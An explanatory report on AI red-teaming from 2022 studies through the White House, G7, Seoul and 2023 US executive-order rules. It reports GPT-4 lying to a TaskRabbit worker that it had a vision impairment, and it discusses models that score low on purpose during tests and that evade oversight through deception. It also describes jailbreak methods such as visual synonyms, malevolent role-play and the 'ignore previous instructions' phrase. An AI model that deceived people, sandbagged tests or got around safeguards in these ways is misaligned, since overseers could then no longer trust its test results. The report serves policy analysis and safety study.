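# Red-teaming in AI commitments and regulation, 2023 to 2026

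## How AI companies tested chatbots before governments took up the practice

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find its flaws before others do. Armies and computer-security teams had done this for decades before AI companies used it on language models, the programs that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. By 2022 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, were running such tests on their own models. In 2023 governments began to ask for these tests, first in voluntary pledges and then in orders, laws and codes of practice.

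Testers use the term "red-teaming" both for trying to get a chatbot to produce an insult and for trying to find out whether it could help somebody build a weapon. A rule that requires "red-teaming" could mean either. To judge whether such rules added anything, one therefore has to know what the companies were already doing before any government asked.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Military red teams also argued against their own side's plans. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Defense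 Department set up formal units to do this, as a guard against groupthink.

The computer security field adopted the attacking half of red-teaming. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would and identify weaknesses to repair. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for much the same work. Majumdar and colleagues think that AI companies then narrowed the practice further, to finding flaws in the model alone.

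Success also became harder to judge when red-teaming moved from networks to chatbots. A team that attacks a network usually knows when it has succeeded, because it has gained access. A language model accepts any sentence as input and can return almost any text, and whether a reply counts as a failure depends on who is judging.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

One practical reason companies wanted people to attack their models was to collect training data. A model trained only to predict internet text will reproduce what is in that text, including abuse and personal data. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers in 2022 relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the developers then train the assistant to give answers that the preference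 model scores highly. Training for harmlessness this way requires many bad answers paired with less bad ones. Ordinary polite users rarely elicit bad answers, so developers need people who deliberately provoke them.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to "make the AI behave badly". Nearly all were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers picked their own topics and talked with the assistant for about four turns. At each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Showing two replies gave workers two chances per turn to catch a failure, and their choices gave Anthropic pairs of replies to use in training. The company collected 38,961 attacks and published them.

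The assistant was one of four types of model and came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The workers didn't know which model they were testing.

| Type of model | How it works | What the attacks showed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Sees one example conversation, with no safety measure | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | Sees 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
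| Rejection sampling | Generates 16 replies, of which the worker sees the two that score as least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, though often because its replies were evasive |
| RLHF | Learns from the preference model's scores | Harder to attack as it grows; level with rejection sampling at the largest size |

The prompted model's result is the study's best argument for using human attackers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, which used fixed lists of prompts, those 14 examples had seemed to make a model much safer. The benefit almost disappeared against people who could change their approach mid-conversation. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that this was because the fixed prompts were less adversarial.

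The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the idea complex and subjective. They measured whether an attack had worked in two ways. Attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and reported success in about 35% of attempts. The preference model also scored every reply, and the researchers kept the worst score from each conversation. The two measures were loosely correlated.

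Three more reviewers then read a sample of 1,000 conversations, and they often disagreed with each other and with the attackers. The attacker and the three reviewers scored 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55.

The same reviewers tagged each conversation by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongs such as lying and cheating. Nearly all of these concern what a chatbot writes. Some attackers asked for bomb or drug recipes, but it was unclear whether the workers knew enough chemistry to tell a working recipe from nonsense. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. About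 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them filled in templates to complete more paid tasks. Anthropic's own staff, attacking the models informally, found a method missing from the published data. They asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, and it did.

Automated red-teaming looked for the same kinds of harm as manual testing. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used one language model to write attacks on another. The attacks led the chatbot to discuss some groups of people offensively, give out phone numbers as its own, and leak private training data.

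Judging whether an attack had succeeded remained difficult. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm while 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition or relied on an automated evaluator to decide. The researchers ran eight such evaluators over the same 1,040 answers from two models, and the share of answers counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated the older model as more vulnerable and another the newer one, though only the second difference remained significant after statistical correction. When a model answered a request for fake news with a silly story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two evaluators flagged it as violent and two treated it as parody. A government that requires tests for "harmful output"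 without specifying how to judge harm leaves that choice to whoever runs the test.

### OpenAI's experts, from DALL-E 2 to GPT-4

OpenAI, by contrast, chose its testers for their expertise. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of outside red-teamers to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. The concerns were still mostly about content, such as bias, harassment and disinformation, but the testers also attacked the model's safeguards. They found that "visual synonyms", requests for something that only looks like a forbidden image, got sexually explicit pictures past those safeguards, which OpenAI strengthened before release.

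Red-teaming covered many more subjects with GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and eventually recruited more than 50. Their fields included fairness, law, healthcare, chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and how the company addressed them, describes the work as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The 2023 US executive order used almost the same phrase. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that it was using "red team" loosely and was looking for clearer terms to avoid "false assurances".

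The experts tested whether GPT-4 could supply information to someone seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put a set of questions to the model and to ordinary search engines and compared how long the research took. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, GPT-4 in some cases saved several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI judged the information most useful to people without scientific training. However, the experts could not get the model to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers tended to be vague or wrong. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to build such a weapon. The experts were not asked to assess how likely anyone was to try.

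The security specialists reported more modest abilities. GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough for it to process at once, but it did poorly at building exploits, the working attacks that make use of a flaw. It could draft a convincing fraudulent email if someone supplied background on the target. Newer models have long since surpassed this early 2023 model, but the experts' question of what a model could do for an attacker still applies. A reply could be polite and still count as a bad result if it helped one.

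The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became the organisation METR, tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running and make copies of itself without human help. Its researchers built a simple loop around the model that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. They then examined whether such a program, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces on a server.

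ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at this, but one episode became famous. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

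The strength of the negative result depends on how thorough ARC's elicitation was. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full abilities in a test, for instance with better tools or extra training. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, meaning train it further for the task, and it never had the final version, which handled longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version before it could reach a reliable judgement.

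Later in 2023, the same team named this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). A summary post, *ARC Evals new report*, reports that casual users without fine-tuning were highly unlikely to get GPT-4 or Claude anywhere near the threshold for this ability. It also reports that the quality of the prompts and surrounding software made a significant difference. A model may therefore score poorly because it was tested with poor prompts or software.

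### Four kinds of testing

All of these exercises were model evaluations, the general term for any structured test of a model, and most were also pre-deployment tests, meaning they took place before release. But they looked for different things, and the differences matter when a legal text has to specify which kind of testing it requires.

Content-harm testing checks whether people can get a system to produce harmful, illegal or discriminatory output. Anthropic's 38,961 attacks are the standard example.

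A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. OpenAI's experts did this when they compared how long it took to answer questions about weapons with GPT-4 and with search engines. Evaluators judge the reply by how useful it is and give little weight to its wording.

Safeguard testing assumes that a model could cause harm and checks whether refusals, filters and other protections hold under attack. The use of visual synonyms to get past DALL-E's defences is an example. A safeguard test and a capability test on the same subject can give opposite results. A model may know a great deal about pathogens but refuse every question about them until someone finds a phrasing that gets past its protections.

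Propensity testing examines what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The nearest example in OpenAI's practice comes from 2024, after governments had taken up red-teaming. Testers found that GPT-4o, a model that holds spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, without being asked to. As Ahmad and colleagues note, such behaviour relates to fraud and impersonation, but the desired behaviour was for the assistant to use only its preset voices.

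By March 2023, some months before the first White House commitments, OpenAI was already testing for more than harmful content. Its GPT-4 tests covered weapons, hacking, autonomous replication and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals. The testing was uneven, though. OpenAI built repeatable tests to compare versions of the model against its content policy, and these measured things like hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. For weapons and hacking, experts probed the model by hand and wrote up what they saw.

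Testing of propensity, or what a model tends to do, was even more limited. OpenAI did measure how often GPT-4 made up facts, which is a kind of tendency, and noted that models may repeat a user's preferred answer back to them. Its report included the lie to the TaskRabbit worker as an example but didn't measure how often the model would do such a thing. OpenAI is also only one company. Anthropic's published 2022 study focused mainly on content, and its researchers recognised the gap, since they proposed bringing in specialist organisations to test subjects that crowdworkers couldn't judge.

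### Four sample findings and four questions

Legal texts that use different words for testing are hard to compare directly. It's easier to take a few concrete findings and see whether each text would have required anyone to look for them. The four findings below are invented.

1. A chatbot writes discriminatory text.
2. A model helps a novice past a hard step towards a biological weapon.
3. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act over many steps, finds and exploits an unknown software flaw.
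4. A model scores low on purpose when it notices a test.

Company practice in early 2023 would have easily caught the discriminatory text, since Anthropic's workers and OpenAI's experts both looked for it. It is less certain that it would have caught the help for a novice. OpenAI's testers asked the right question, but they were specialists estimating what a layperson might gain, and the weapons results include no trial with actual novices. OpenAI also had people looking for something close to the software flaw, but GPT-4 wasn't good enough to produce it.

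The deliberate low score would probably have gone unnoticed, because none of the five tasks that OpenAI lists from ARC's work checks whether a model is holding back. This finding also casts the most doubt on the others, because a model that hides its abilities during testing would make the weapons and hacking results falsely reassuring.

Four questions apply to every text: what must developers test, who does the testing, how do they do it, and what follows from a bad result? GPT-4's testing was broad in scope, for the reasons above. OpenAI chose the testers, and it acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its way of finding them favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already concerned about. These experts worked with early versions of the model and with versions whose protections were unfinished.

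OpenAI used the findings. For example, it gathered extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse requests about dangerous chemicals, and it reported that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Both steps were voluntary, and ARC's role was no more binding. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post, reproduces a statement in which METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, that it had never meant to claim it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that the tests had been "informal pilots".

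## The White House voluntary commitments and how companies kept them

On 21 July 2023, seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would red-team their new models. This was one of eight commitments in the White House document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which had no legal force. The companies intended to honour them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, and the administration described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

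### What the companies promised to test

Commitment 1 is the promise to red-team. For every major public release of a new model within scope, each company would test with its own staff and with outsiders, including independent experts in the relevant subjects. The testers would give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways in which a system makes it easier for people to design, obtain or use weapons
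- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of tool use and of interaction between systems, including a model's capacity to control physical equipment
- self-replication, meaning a model's capacity to make copies of itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Of the listed risks, only societal risks are mainly about what a chatbot writes. The others call for dangerous-capability evaluations, so the July text already covered much more than content-harm testing. The list closely resembles OpenAI's work on GPT-4, including the self-replication that ARC had tested, and the companies may largely have written down what the most thorough among them was already doing. But it omits two subjects from the GPT-4 tests, nuclear weapons and jailbreaks. Jailbreaks come up only in commitment 2, where the companies agree to share information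 about "attempts to circumvent safeguards".

The White House called model evaluation, including red-teaming, "an open area of scientific inquiry". It did not specify a method, a minimum number of testers or hours, a standard for judging whether a test was thorough enough, or what a company had to do after a bad result. The introduction includes a duty to make sure that products are safe before release, but none of the eight commitments makes this a condition for releasing a model. A company would have kept commitment 1 by testing its model, even if the tests showed that the model could help someone build a weapon.

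Under commitment 6, the companies promised to publish reports on all significant model releases within scope. Each report would cover the model's abilities and limits, its effects on fairness and bias, and the safety evaluations the company had run. Companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. The reports would also include the results of any adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to release and, under commitment 1, a description of the company's red-teaming procedures.

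### Which models, and who would check

The July commitments applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. They therefore covered no model then on the market. They also didn't require a company that trailed the leaders to test a new chatbot before releasing it to millions of people.

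It is also unclear what "current" means. If the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, the commitments cover more models every year as ordinary models overtake GPT-4. If the frontier moves, they cover only models more powerful than all earlier ones. Either reading suits dangerous capabilities better than harmful content, because a new dangerous ability will probably appear first in the strongest model, whereas even a weak model can write a racist joke.

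In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most were not competing to build the world's most powerful model, so the July scope would have covered little of their work. The White House's revised text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one. Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

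The September text also has a qualification that the July one lacks. Companies would attend to the five areas "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a firm like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to be able to copy itself. But it also lets a company decide what its model might be capable of before anyone has tested it, even though a large part of the purpose of testing is to find that out.

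Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted on the day of the announcement that the pledges lacked details on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer of the non-profit Common Sense Media told them that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". The administration presented the arrangement as temporary, calling the commitments a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), where it also announced that it was preparing an executive order.

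Three of the four sample findings fall within the July text. Discriminatory writing counts as a societal risk. A model that helps a novice past a hard step towards a biological weapon lowers "barriers to entry". An agent that finds and exploits an unknown software flaw comes under both cyber capabilities and tool use. But the text also says that such abilities can be useful for defence and might belong in a product, so a company could look for this ability, find it and reasonably release the model anyway.

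All five areas are kinds of harm. None of them concerns whether the tests can be trusted, so they don't cover a model that scores low on purpose. The list is open-ended, so a company was free to add this problem. But a company could also have tested such a model in all five areas, published the falsely reassuring results and still kept its promise.

### Hackers test eight chatbots at DEF CON

In August 2023 the White House backed a large public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people spent two and a half days trying to make eight chatbots misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reported that the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the testing platform. The organisers were AI Village, a community of machine-learning and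 security specialists, and the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence.

In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the event's organisers recalls using Anthropic's 2022 study of crowdworkers to explain the idea to the conference and to AI companies. Then ChatGPT came out, its users began posting its failures online, and the companies lost interest in inviting hackers to find more. The organisers had given up by the end of January 2023. They revived the plan with a trial at the South by Southwest festival in March, which caught the attention of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office liked how well the event matched its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as privacy and discrimination. The companies signed up once the White House was involved.

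Alan Mislove, an official at that office, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the office had helped design the challenge and that the event was in line with the companies' July commitment to outside testing by independent experts.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 tasks and match each to one or more of the blueprint's principles. Participants tried to get a model to do a sum wrong, invent a law, defame a public figure, claim to be human or explain how to spy on someone. A few tasks tested the model's protections. In one, the model was supposed to keep a credit card number secret. In another, it played a company's systems administrator, and participants had to talk it into giving them administrator rights. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation and graders decided whether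 it counted.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives the success rates from the organisers' final report. The table lists these rates beside the number of conversations, which comes from the slides.

| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Do a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a geographical feature | 1,069 | 61% |
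| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Grant administrator rights | 1,378 | More than half |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The 76% is the share of reported math errors that graders accepted, not the share of sums that the models got wrong. Across all tasks, graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or about 42%. Participants held 17,469 conversations in all, so graders accepted roughly one flaw for every six or seven conversations.

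The results cannot be used to rank the companies, either. The organisers hid the models' identities and published the data without company labels. The models were also hard to compare because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra layers of protection, according to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

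Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the final report. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) concluded that "the mice are winning" the cat-and-mouse game over safeguards. ITPro Today's article described the chatbots as rather hard to trick into breaking their rules but very easy to lead into error. The numbers fit the second reading better. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise did work. When one participant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the report, took this as a reason for companies and regulators to worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already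 believe.

That finding is useful, but it is only about content. David Karnowski, a student who took part, told Michigan Public (2023) that the point was to learn whether the models were "producing harmful information and misinformation". Almost all of the 21 tasks tested for harmful content, with a little safeguard testing. None was about weapons or self-replication. Participants in the administrator task, which sounds like hacking, only had to persuade a chatbot in a made-up company and did not attack real software. Of the four sample findings, participants could have found only the discriminatory text.

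The organisers had decent reasons for this. They expected teenagers to attend and chose tasks to suit them, and a crowded conference hall is a poor place to test whether a chatbot can explain how to culture a pathogen. They had also designed most of the event before the companies made their July promises. Even so, people who knew red-teaming only from news about DEF CON would have thought it much narrower than the testing the seven companies had just agreed to.

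The organisers changed the format in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that year's event as less flashy and more procedural. Participants worked on a single model and practised reporting its flaws, whereas participants in 2023 had looked for one-off prompts that would make several models fail.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

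No one was assigned to check whether companies kept the commitments, so outside researchers eventually did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 signatories on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

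The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worse on red-teaming, averaging 35% over three indicators.

| Indicator | What a company had to show in public | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Testing by its own staff, described separately from outside testing, that covered misuse, societal risks and national security | 7: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
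| External red-teaming | An organised exercise, with a description of what the outside testers did | 8: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Coverage of risks | Red-teaming in all the areas that commitment 1 lists | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |

Six companies scored zero on all three: Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce. Inflection was one of the original seven.

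A zero means that Wang and colleagues found insufficient public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Adobe, for instance, red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but got no point for internal testing because it was unclear which risks the testers had covered. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy and fairness, but got no point for coverage because nothing it published mentioned self-replication or the effects of tool use. Amazon may have tested for these without disclosing it.

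Wang and colleagues add that, outside commitment 6, the companies never promised to publish such evidence. This seems too generous for red-teaming, because commitment 1 includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures in public reports. A company that tested a model within scope and published nothing about it still fell short. But the researchers scored each company on its flagship model, and a July signatory had arguably promised nothing about a flagship that trailed the industry frontier.

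A company could also earn a point for limited testing. Stability AI earned its point for external red-teaming by taking part in the DEF CON event, where nobody tested for weapons, self-replication or attacks on real software. The coverage indicator is the most informative of the three because only it depends on the full list of risks. Only two of the 16 companies met it.

Companies also published their results inconsistently. The researchers counted five companies (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) that reported the results of adversarial testing used to judge whether a model was fit for release. Five reported safety evaluations for severe risks, and only Anthropic and OpenAI did both. IBM got credit for reporting adversarial tests but none for red-teaming, probably because the criteria differ. To earn the red-teaming points, a company had to separate internal from external work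 and specify the risks, which a general account of adversarial testing wouldn't do.

It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. More than 15 months passed between the September signing and the scoring, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the later group scored lower because it ran out of time. They suspect that the July commitments suited the first seven companies' businesses better. The two companies with full marks for red-teaming, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both been red-teaming their models since 2022, so their scores are poor evidence that the White House caused the testing, though they are good evidence that it was broad. The researchers recommend that future pledges require a public report after six months, partly so that readers can see what a company changed because it signed.

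### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

Other governments soon took up the White House list. At the end of October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code is also voluntary, but it is open to any organisation that develops advanced AI, including universities and public bodies. Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the July commitments and would extend them beyond the United States.

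Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* quotes warnings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The White House list covered similar risks but omitted nuclear ones. The G7 also extends the concern about self-replication to models that train other models. The guiding principles behind its code call for internal and independent external testing "through a combination of methods such as red-teaming", both before and after release. The same principle asks organisations to put "appropriate mitigation" in place for the risks they find. This goes further than the seven companies' promise to the White House to look for problems, although the G7 lets each organisation decide what mitigation is appropriate.

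That same week, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collected safety practices for companies to consider before a summit that the UK was about to host. Six of its nine processes came from the July commitments. One of the additions, "responsible capability scaling", was more demanding. A company that follows it decides in advance how much risk is too much, sets out which protections it will need at each level of risk, and prepares to pause development or release if they aren't ready. The government wanted these thresholds to be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Companies could choose among the nine processes, and none was required.

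Companies accepted much of that idea in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the UK and South Korea hosted. Sixteen of them agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Nine had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

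Each company promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless it had adequate protections. It would assess its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, and check how close they were to a threshold. If it couldn't keep the risk below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy" the model. This attached a consequence to test results, which the White House commitments had not done. The EU's Code of Practice later used risk tiers, a related idea.

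However, the companies kept most of the decisions. They would choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model had reached one. Independent evaluators and governments might also run tests, but again only as appropriate. The commitments were narrower than the September 2023 text, covering only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

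The Seoul commitments also changed what red-teaming meant, with companies promising internal and external red-teaming "for severe and novel threats". The red-teaming promise no longer mentions bias and discrimination, which was one of the five areas in 2023, and societal risks appear separately as a research subject. A company could therefore keep its Seoul promise without checking whether its chatbot writes discriminatory text.

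Helping a novice with a biological weapon is clearly covered. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to work on shared risk thresholds, with biological and chemical weapons as their leading examples. An agent that exploits an unknown software flaw is covered if the company treats cyberattacks as a severe risk and sets a threshold for them.

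These commitments also fail to address models that deliberately score low on tests, and the omission matters more here than in the White House commitments. If a company has promised to stop at a threshold, a model that hides its abilities can lead the company to cross it unknowingly. Some companies have partly addressed this in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to elicit a model's full abilities as a shared feature of these policies. Thorough elicitation might reveal an ability that a model is hiding, but companies that intend to be thorough may not succeed.

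### Did companies keep the Seoul promises?

One of the Seoul promises required each company to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its thresholds and its plans for meeting them, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Shortly after that deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one component of the pledge. This test is strict, because a company would fail it even if it published a framework with only one part missing.

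The situation had improved somewhat by December 2025, when METR counted 20 signatories, four of whom had joined after the summit, and twelve companies with published safety policies. METR found that the policies' common elements included conditions for halting deployment and for halting development. In their update to the International AI Safety Report, a group of independent experts also counted twelve companies with frameworks but found that implementation could be mixed (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

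Publication is the easiest part to check. Until one of a company's models reaches a threshold, it is much harder to know whether the company would hold back a valuable model, and the company decides when a threshold has been reached. The Seoul signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why. A company whose model is close to a threshold can therefore stop, add protections, or publish a new framework with a higher threshold.

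## The definition and the reporting duty in the 2023 US executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave legal force to part of what the companies had promised in July. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. The order told the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, includes discriminatory output in its definition of red-teaming but omits it from the list of results to report.

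### A definition that covers almost any test

Under section 3(d), AI red-teaming is any "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Testers often work in a controlled environment and together with the developer, the clause adds, and most often they form dedicated "red teams" that use adversarial methods. It gives these examples of what they might find:

- harmful or discriminatory outputs
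- unforeseen or undesirable system behaviours
- limitations
- potential risks from misuse of the system

The definition lists content-harm testing first but is much wider. "Undesirable system behaviours" covers propensity, and "misuse" covers both dangerous capabilities and safeguards that fail under attack. The examples follow the words "such as", so other flaws count too.

The words "often" and "most often" also mean that a test can qualify as red-teaming without anyone acting as an attacker. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that security specialists usually reserve "red-teaming" for imitating an adversary. They argued that the order's use of the term arguably covers penetration tests, bug bounties, and automated scans. They welcomed tests for discrimination and bad advice, but warned against treating such different methods as the same.

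They also noticed that the order gave independent researchers no role. US law protects some good-faith security research, but it was unclear whether that protection covered someone who tricked a chatbot into giving abusive replies. An independent researcher testing for the first flaw listed in the definition might therefore have been taking a legal risk.

### What developers had to report

A definition obliges nobody to do anything. The duty is in section 4.2(a)(i)(C), which has a permanent part and a temporary one. The permanent part covers results from "relevant" red-teaming based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until that guidance existed, developers had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

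- whether a model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it can find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them
- whether it can affect events, real or virtual, by using software or tools
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

In either case, developers also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, for example by strengthening a model's protections.

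The interim list closely follows the July commitments but omits chemical and radiological weapons, as well as societal risks such as bias. A developer that tested its chatbot for racist output was red-teaming under the order's definition, but the interim list didn't require it to report the results to the government.

The order doesn't explain the omission. One likely reason is that the definition had to serve the whole order, which also asked for recommendations to federal agencies on testing the generative AI they use. Biased output matters a great deal in that setting. The reporting duty, by contrast, rested on a national defence law, which is an awkward basis for asking about bias. The order also dealt with discrimination separately. According to the law firm Covington's summary, the Attorney General was to coordinate civil rights offices, and housing and credit agencies were to tackle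 discrimination in their own fields.

### Dual-use models and the problem of deception

The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". Under section 3(k), such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The clause gives three examples of such risks:

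- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. The definition is based on the model's capabilities and does not cover harmful wording.

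The third example is the hardest to match with the interim list. It overlaps with self-replication, since a model that copies itself to another server may escape its operators' control. It also overlaps with the use of tools to influence events, if a model uses them to disable monitoring. But a model can deceive its overseers without self-replication or tools, by giving false answers in a test. The interim list doesn't clearly cover that case, so the order treated deception as a mark of a dangerous model without clearly requiring developers to report tests for it.

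NIST's guidance could have closed this gap, because the permanent part of the reporting duty was not limited to the four subjects. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) treated evasion of human control as a separate subject to ask companies about, and suggested asking how robust their methods were for detecting deceptive models.

### Thresholds in computing power

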